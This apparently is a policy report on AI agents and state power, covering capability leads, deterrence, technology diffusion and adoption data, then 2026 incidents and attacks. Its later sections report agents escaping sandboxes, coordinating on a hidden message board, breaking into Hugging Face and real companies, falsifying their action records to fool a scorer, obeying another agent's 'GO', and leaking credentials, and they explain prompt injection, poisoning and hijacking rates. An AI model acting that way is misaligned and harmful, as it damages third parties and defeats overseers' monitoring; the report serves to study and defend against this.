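A lead in capability does not necessarily become a lead in power. Being 64 times better at finding software flaws adds little once an agent has found all the flaws in a network. The leader could also reach the limit of what its agents can do first, which would give the follower time to catch up. But if a certain level of capability made it possible to disable an enemy's defences, six months as the only country at that level could be enough to turn the lead into power.

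Burtsev's simulations show how much the outcome depends on unknown quantities. The time from human-level AI to a much more capable system ranged from 72 years with no feedback to less than six months with the strongest feedback. A rival six months behind would hardly be affected in the first case but would be too late to catch up in the second. Burtsev chose these inputs to illustrate different outcomes, so the simulations do not show which is more likely.

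### From a lead in AI to economic dominance

One route to power is ordinary economic growth. The United States produces about 26% of world output at market exchange rates. Suppose agents raised its growth to 10% a year while everyone else grew at 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 26/74, or 0.35, and it passes half of world output when the ratio reaches 1:

(26/74) × (1.10/1.03)^t = 1, which gives t ≈ 16 years

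At 30% annual growth, it would take about four and a half years. Neither rate is close to anything in the current data on agents, and no large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30%.

The result also depends on rivals' growth staying at 3%. If they copied enough of the technology to grow at 7% while the leader grew at 10%, the leader would need about 38 years to pass half. Slow adoption in the leading country would lengthen that time.

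Faster AI research might not produce such growth, because the gains may stay concentrated in programming and mathematics. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences between countries could become large differences in power if the acceleration spread to the broader capabilities that most of the economy needs.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Aschenbrenner argues that the leader's military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find missiles and submarines, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors. Amadori and colleagues add that cyberattacks could disable an opponent's ability to retaliate.

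The leader would need near-perfect results from such methods. Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and the leader can destroy or intercept each one with 99% reliability. On average, four would get through. If failures were independent, the leader would need about 99.97% reliability per warhead for a 90% chance of stopping them all. In practice, failures might be linked. A mistake in the leader's software could let many warheads through, though a flaw in the rival's command network could also disable every missile at once. The leader could not test the whole system realistically before relying on it, and the rival could add warheads or hide them better.

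History also suggests that a much stronger country cannot always make its rivals obey. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had by far the largest economy, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that the American arsenal was small and that superintelligence would give a much greater advantage. That may be true, but the argument depends on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated.

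Nuclear deterrence does not protect a country from every kind of pressure. The leading country could win export markets, break into government networks or supply a neighbour with better weapons without giving its rival a reason to start a nuclear war. A durable lead of this kind is easier to imagine than a decisive strategic advantage, and it could still do the rival serious harm.

### Sabotage by rivals

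Rivals that cannot catch up may try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state that tries to dominate through AI should expect others to disrupt its projects, first with spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope the threat will deter states from seeking dominance.

In its memo, SCSP proposes that the United States have such options too, with plans to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AI systems that others turn into weapons against it. A rival could easily see these plans as a threat to its own research, because the same model can both design medicines and break into networks.

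How well sabotage works depends on what it damages. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If an attacker corrupts a training run and the engineers restore a copy from the previous week, the lead hardly changes. If the attacker secretly alters the training data and nobody notices for three months, the lead could halve. Destroying a large data centre could set the leader back by years, but it would be an open attack on a country that may have nuclear weapons.

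Deterrence also requires rivals to know when to act. Satellites can spot a reactor or missile site but not a better algorithm, and Anthropic's unreleased models show that a company can be months ahead of what outsiders see. If feedback crossed the threshold, progress might look ordinary at first, so a government that waited for clear proof could act too late. A government that acted on suspicion might attack a project that would never have given anyone dominance.

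## Does the gain go to the country that leads or the one that spreads the technology?

A lead in AI research adds little to a country's strength until its offices, factories and armed forces use the results. One theory holds that a country gains power by dominating a new industry, while a rival theory holds that it does so by getting a new technology into use across its whole economy. Historical evidence better supports the second theory, but current data are too poor to show in which country agents are spreading fastest.

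### Two theories of technology and power

In the older theory, a country gains power by dominating *leading sectors*, new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The country earns high profits until rivals copy it, and those profits pay for further power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, writes that great powers have historically become dominant through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

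Jeffrey Ding rejects this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over time and have uses in most of the economy. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies matter only once they reach their potential users. Spreading a general-purpose technology across the economy takes decades and requires what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

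Suppose country A builds the best agents. Its AI industry makes up 2% of its economy and doubles in size, which raises output by 2%. Country B builds no agents but buys A's, and uses them to raise productivity by 5% across 60% of its economy. Its output rises by 3%, less whatever it pays A. A would do better still if it also spread its agents widely, but inventing them doesn't guarantee that it will.

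A defender of the leading-sector theory could answer that A can cut off B's supply. That threat is weaker if B can run open-weight models on its own computers.

### Dyes and machine tools before 1914

One of Ding's historical cases covers the decades before the First World War, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Germany was a stronger candidate than the United States under the leading-sector theory. Its companies made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes, and Germans had won five Nobel Prizes in chemistry by 1913, before any American had won one.

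Ding attributes America's rise to machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that the parts became interchangeable. Manufacturers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted them. By Ding's figures, American industry in 1907 used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. The United States did not lead the world in science, but its new state colleges trained many practical mechanical engineers, and its engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts.

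The case is good evidence that dominating an advanced industry is not enough. It is weaker evidence that wide use of machine tools caused America's rise, because the country also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and millions of immigrants.

Germany's chemists did strengthen its army, however. When Britain's blockade cut off nitrate imports in the First World War, a new German process for making ammonia kept the explosives factories running. A country that leads in cyber agents might likewise gain a military advantage long before agents change its economy.

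### Why electric motors took forty years

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). The productivity gains came later still. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital it used, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929.

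In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the move from this arrangement to motors on individual machines. Simplified, it had three steps:

1. The owner replaces the steam engine with an electric motor. The shafts, belts and building stay as they were.
2. Several motors each turn a shorter shaft that drives a group of related machines. Engineers called this *group drive*.
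3. Each machine gets its own motor, an arrangement known as *unit drive*. The shafts and belts disappear.

Only the third step let owners change the factory itself. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. Buildings could have a single storey and lighter walls, since they no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

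Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Their old factories still worked, so replacing them was rarely profitable, and grid electricity became much cheaper only during the First World War. Once companies built new plants in the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

David and Wright credit other causes besides motors. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and to keep reliable workers. Ford also explained its assembly-line methods openly, which helped other manufacturers copy them.

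The supply office that gives an agent its rerouting jobs but keeps its old forms and signatures is at the first of the three steps, like a factory that installs a better engine in the same building. It is less certain that agents will spread as widely as motors did, since programming still accounts for so much of their use.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the *productivity J-curve*, because a graph of measured productivity is shaped like a J.

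Suppose 100 people in a benefits office process 100,000 claims a month. For a year, ten of them clean up old records and write new procedures for agents, so the office processes only 90,000 a month. Measured productivity drops by 10%. When the ten return, the new arrangement lets the office process 120,000 a month. The office processed 120,000 fewer claims during the year of preparation, and it makes up the difference in six months.

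Part of the dip is a measurement error. The ten employees produced clean records, which are valuable, but statisticians count only the claims. In later years the records help to process claims, but nobody counts them as an input, so the office looks more productive than it is.

The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse for weak results. Failed projects also start with a dip, so a dip doesn't show that gains will follow. A more useful sign is whether companies have made the investment that should precede the rise. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 American small-business owners in August 2026, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All of the owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they were probably more ambitious than most. Many companies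 that report no gain may have hardly started to reorganise, rather than having reached the bottom of the J.

### What an army can absorb

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, developed *adoption-capacity theory* to explain how military inventions spread. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a force needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates in order to adopt an invention.

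Horowitz measures the financial burden by the cost of each unit and by whether the technology also has civilian uses, which tend to lower the cost. Organisational capacity is harder to measure, and his indicators for it include how much a force spends on experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task, and how old it is, since old organisations accumulate people who can block change. The more money and reorganisation an invention requires, the fewer rivals can copy it and the longer the first user's advantage lasts.

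| Invention | Financial cost | Reorganisation required | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | A few large navies |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower | A few states, while others relied on allies |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High for established groups | Mostly younger groups |

Aircraft carriers also show that a country can invent a technology and still be slower than others to make full use of it. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades its air force, rather than its navy, controlled the aircraft on British carriers. By 1942, the American and Japanese navies had gone further than Britain's in using carriers as their main striking force.

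Agents are cheap by military standards. The first ship in the US Navy's newest class of carrier cost about $13 billion. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day. At that rate, $13 billion would pay for almost 22,000 people to use agents for a year of 250 working days. Open-weight models are free to download, though running them still takes chips.

The reorganisation is much harder. To get the full benefit, an army would have to give agents authority that officers now hold and combine databases whose owners have resisted sharing them, as has happened at the Pentagon. It would also have to promote people for supervising agents well, though its promotion boards only know how to judge the old jobs.

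By these two measures, agents have most in common with suicide bombing, which cost little but which many established groups never took up. Critics of Horowitz's theory writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, dispute its account of that case, arguing that an organisation's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. The dispute makes no difference for the Pentagon, which is both old and enormous. It matters more for an old but small force, which would be expected to struggle if judged by its age but not if judged by its size.

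A force can sometimes avoid the problem by starting a new organisation. Ukraine gave drones their own branch of the armed forces in 2024, so officers in the older branches no longer had to approve every change. A separate branch is harder to set up for AI agents, because they are mainly used in the headquarters and supply offices that every branch already has.

If adoption-capacity theory is right, an army will gain only a temporary lead from having agents, since rivals can get them too, but it could gain a lasting lead by reorganising around them.

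### How many companies use AI?

The best long-running data come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. The survey asks whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks, as quoted in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. So a bakery whose owner asked a chatbot to word one advertisement counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents.

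Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20% of U.S. businesses said they used AI, and 20 to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Dror Poleg's dashboard, with data to August, shows that about a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest use AI.

Older figures in the series are not comparable with newer ones, because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which a company could take to exclude its accounts or its advertising (Federal Reserve, 2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old question to estimate a rate of 11% that autumn, giving large employers more weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, used the new question and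 gives an employment-weighted rate of 32% for November to January. Comparing the two figures would make it appear that AI use had almost tripled in a few months.

Even for a single country in a single winter, the answer depends heavily on the question:

| What the survey counted in the United States | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
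| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| People who used generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Companies whose executives reported using any AI technology | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |

The third figure comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the last from *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper based on a survey that asked executives at about 6,000 companies in four countries the same questions. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the paper, gives adoption rates of 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

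These figures are the most useful for comparing countries because they share a definition, but they cover older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. Only 41% of the companies used language models to generate text, the most common use. American executives expected AI to raise their company's productivity by 2.3% over the next three years, compared with 0.9% in Germany. The expected American gain is about two and a half times as large, although the American adoption rate is only a fifth higher. That fits Ding's emphasis on how well a country uses a technology, but executives' expectations may only reflect national optimism.

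None of these surveys covers agents alone. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that in the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of the owners who used AI used agents, or about 15% of all the owners surveyed. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey of workers at small American businesses. Half used AI, but only 6% of those users, or about 3% of all the workers surveyed, automated whole workflows with little human involvement.

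In his book, Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to build the skills that AI requires. In the survey of small-business workers, only about one respondent in ten had been offered formal AI training, which suggests that much of this work remains.

### What China has promised for 2027 and 2030

*Firm Data on AI* does not cover China, whose government has the most ambitious published targets. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the "AI Plus" plan, aims for a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Meeting the 2030 target would not necessarily mean that nine in ten Chinese companies were using agents.

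The plan's 70% target is much looser, because in the Chinese original it applies to "applications such as new-generation smart devices and agents". Agents are one example in an open-ended list and have no target of their own. The smart devices include internet-connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, household appliances and wearables. China Electronics News (2025) describes the 70% as an optimistic estimate and gives cars, phones and smart-home equipment as examples of the devices.

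The plan does not define the rate either. The rate could mean the share of people, households or companies that have at least one such product, or the share of new products sold that qualify. If 75% of adults owned an AI phone and 3% of companies used agents, officials could reasonably declare the 2027 target met. The English translation adds to the confusion by using "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, although the Chinese uses the same word for both.

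Local governments have already started to set more ambitious targets than the national plan. Chongqing's municipal government (2025) aims to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027, and its later plan (2026) keeps the goal of 90% for 2030. Officials who must quickly meet an undefined target will be tempted to count phones, much as Pentagon managers have reason to count users.

The rest of the plan is more serious. It encourages companies to build AI into their organisational structures and business processes, the step that the factory owners of 1900 put off. It also calls for training in AI skills, common technical standards, test sites that whole industries can share, and more tolerance of failed trials. Ding's theory supports measures of this kind. Carrying them out could give China a real advantage, but the headline percentages do not measure whether it has carried them out.

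### Can agents install themselves?

An AI agent can do some of the work of introducing agents. It can read thirty-year-old software, match two stock databases that use different part numbers, write the program that connects them and draft a manual for the staff. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, so if agents do this work well, their gains may come without the long delay that followed electrification.

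AI is already spreading faster than electric motors did. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of people in Allen's data used generative AI for work, while motors took about two decades to go from less than 5% of factory power to half. But the comparison overstates the difference, because the AI figure counts users, and a person can try a chatbot in a minute, while the motor figure measures the share of factory power that motors supplied.

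The bottleneck formula can be used to estimate how much time agents could save by installing themselves. Suppose a logistics command needs 60 months to reorganise around agents. Software, data and manuals take 24 months, and the other 36 are spent agreeing who may approve what, trying out the new arrangement and moving people to different jobs. If agents handled the software, data and manuals ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 38 months. Finishing almost two years before a rival might give the command a lead that lasts a whole war, but the reorganisation would still take more than three years.

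Agents could shorten the remaining 36 months a little by drafting the new rules or simulating a trial. They can't make a colonel give up the right to sign, or persuade one office to hand its data to another. Agents might also ease some of the obstacles that small-business workers named, by helping the 41% who did not see how AI applied to their business and the 41% who lacked skills. But they could make matters worse for the 47% who worried about privacy or security, since an agent that reorganises an office needs access to nearly everything in it.

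Economies can also get around slow reorganisation through new companies, which can build their work around agents from the first day and take customers from older companies that never changed. New plants helped spread electrification in much the same way in the 1920s. Armies don't face this kind of competition until a war starts.

Self-installing agents would also weaken Ding's theory, because a country would need fewer skilled people to spread the technology. That would not necessarily favour the country that invented them. An agent that can connect databases in the United States can also do so in Brazil, and its maker will usually want to sell it in both countries. If the inventor refused to export its best agents, buyers abroad would have more reason to improve an open-weight model until it was good enough.

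## What goes wrong when agents are deployed at scale?

Even rare errors happen often once an organisation runs enough agents. Pentagon staff reportedly built 100,000 agents in two weeks. If an organisation ran that many and each took 100 actions a day, together they would take 10 million actions a day. If one action in 100,000 went seriously wrong, the organisation would have 100 serious errors a day.

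Agents could still be an improvement on people. In work that takes 10 million actions a day, people who made a serious error once in every 10,000 actions would make 1,000 errors a day, while agents with a tenth of that error rate would make 100. But agents are cheap to run, so an organisation would probably give them far more to do than people ever did. If the number of actions grew tenfold, the agents would also make 1,000 errors a day, although they would get much more work done. A review that caught 95% of those errors would still miss 50 a day.

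This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. But in the most serious incident of 2026, agents learned from one another, so hundreds did the same wrong thing within hours.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second describes what researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

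The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag, and an automated scorer marks the result. Each agent ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to work alone and offline. However, the sandboxes all had access to one internal service that supplied software packages, and agents found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

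Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of these were impossible because the weakness could not be used in the way the task required, which the test's designers had not realised. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
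| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity crashes the package service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the message board, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers |
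| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it links them to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, a small minority of those launched. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly took part.

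The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports assumed that they wanted to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

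The agents divided up the work. One of them gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents that had almost used up their budgets to run experiments that would help the rest, even though running them would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. Every case they saw was a small trial, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people. But the same technique could also mislead a person who relies on that record.

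Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that paused for this reason, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

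### Why OpenAI didn't stop it sooner

Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the training that had contributed to the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed the limits of its environment, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The model also rarely gave up, which is useful on hard tasks. But when a task can't be done by permitted means, an agent that keeps trying has only forbidden options left.

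OpenAI had also switched off protections that it gives its customers, to measure what the models could do. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. By that ratio, seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700, but seven might still have been enough, since a single agent found the credentials and shared them with all the others.

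OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

People had missed warnings too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The team that saw the message board in May did not get the news to the managers who handled the July crash, so the managers repaired the service without knowing what had overloaded it. Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI did not immediately know what its agents had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already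 had been because of the attack.

The independent inquiry is good evidence about what the agents did, but it covers less than a week of activity and does not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. The investigators could not run the main model. They also had too much material to read, so they used AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse most of it.

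### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

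The tests told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests, the internet connection was live. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database that held several hundred rows of the company's data.
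- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
- *An unreleased research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. In July the company blamed the test set-up more than the models. That explanation fits the false information about internet access, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. A wider search later found a fourth incident, and Anthropic says all four came from tests built by the same partner.

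In another case, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Here too, the model ran without its usual protections against hacking.

Other incidents involved more ordinary work. In September, news emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into a national healthcare database in Australia while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. OpenAI also disclosed that agents searching US government websites had exceeded their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, all of it public.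 Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, and it landed on a page with a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions banned logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban filling in forms. The website marked the tip as spam; otherwise, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days later, according to the dates in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip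 on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

### What the tests reveal about agents in ordinary use

The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims are poor evidence of how often a supply or payroll agent would misbehave, because they happened under conditions that a company buying an agent to reconcile invoices would not deliberately create. The developers had told the models to hack something, removed safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, set tasks that nobody could complete.

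It may do some of it by accident, though. Impossible tasks are common at work, such as finding a receipt that was never issued or meeting a deadline that has already passed. Anthropic says that most of the behaviour it disclosed in October was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. OpenAI independently named persistence as a cause of the Hugging Face attack. An invoice agent with the same tendency might invent the missing receipt.

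Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, told ITPro that the risk "goes up dramatically" when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. Agents also save the most labour on such tasks. As agents become capable of longer tasks, organisations will have more reason to leave them alone, and a persistent agent will have more time to get round an obstacle.

Some direct evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a software company's coding assistant that needed one access token from a file. The file also held passwords for the company's live systems, and the assistant sent all of it to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The assistant was doing the job an engineer had given it and had not been attacked. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells tools for monitoring such software, and one case cannot show how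 common the problem is.

Slow detection is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic know their models better than any customer does, yet both took weeks or months to discover some of these incidents. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclosure. That period may include time spent on repairs, but an organisation whose agents make 100 serious errors a day would accumulate 7,000 over 70 days.

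The public record doesn't contain enough information to calculate an error rate for deployed agents. Manifold counts only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody publishes the number of actions that agents take without harm. Fewer than a quarter of the reports fully explained the cause, so other organisations often cannot tell whether their agents have the same fault.

### What the incidents cost the developers

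After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning stage of training for the latest models it meant to release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired, and training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

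In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers did not wait long for an upgrade.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. In October it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. This also creates a safety risk, because a model tested only without real internet access may behave differently when a customer connects it.

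The pauses were short compared with the months it takes to develop each new model, and they allowed real repairs, but they did not settle whether the systems are now secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

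### How an enemy can turn an agent

In all these cases the agents failed without an attacker. An enemy can cause similar failures on purpose without breaking into the agent's computer.

*Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads, meant to make it follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any in the outside material. The supply agent that reroutes helicopter parts has to read carriers' price lists. If one list contained a hidden line telling AI readers to use a different bank account, the officer would see only prices, but the agent might redirect the payment.

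*Poisoned data* misleads an agent with false information rather than instructions. An enemy might alter a port's published rules so that the port appears to accept lithium batteries. The agent would send the crates there, and if it stored the false rule in its memory, it would make the same mistake at the next closure. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not catch the false rule.

A *compromised tool* gives an attacker whatever access the agent has. The allied security agencies describe a case in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and goes on to approve payments. Claude Mythos 5 unintentionally demonstrated how fast malicious software can spread. Its package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. The model had no prior information about the company, but used credentials from that system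 to get further into its network.

A *stolen identity* lets an attacker pose as the agent. Agents identify themselves with passwords or digital keys, and anyone who copies one can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. Because agents work quickly and at all hours, unusual activity under an agent's name attracts less attention than the same activity under a clerk's.

Attackers can also exploit groups of agents. The agent that resumed its attack when it read "GO" had accepted an order from another agent that had no authority to give one. Agents that trust each other's messages this easily would obey an enemy who could post to the same board. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

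### How often the attacks work

Measured success rates for hijacking attacks depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as office email and banking. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The best new attack the institute's testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A low success rate for familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist an enemy who has studied it.

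Newer models resist better, but attackers can keep trying. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives results on a set of strong prompt injection attacks:

| Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds at least once | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The last column is 1 − 0.953^n, where n is the number of attempts. The measured rate is well below it at 100 attempts, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack almost every time and been much weaker against others. Defenders can concentrate on the kinds the model resists poorly. But an attacker who fails with one kind of message can switch to another, and an email costs almost nothing to send.

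These figures are old for this field, and the models on sale in late 2026 may do considerably better. But even a much lower rate would matter at scale. If a planted message worked on one agent in 1,000, and 100,000 agents read the page containing it, the attacker would control 100 agents.

Governments assume in their advice that some attacks will succeed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data. Language models have no such separation, so the centre advises designers to limit the damage that a misled model can do.

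The allied security agencies' guidance supports the same conclusion. Its rules on least privilege and human approval prevent the supply agent from paying into a false bank account without the officer's consent, but they don't make the agent any better at spotting one.

Outside testing can also find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI said in 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, and that it had changed its products in response to some of them. Such tests help less when a buyer connects the model to tools that the testers never saw.

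### Broad permissions

The permissions that make an agent useful are often the ones that make its mistakes expensive. A rough formula for the expected harm in a day is:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of a serious error × average damage per error

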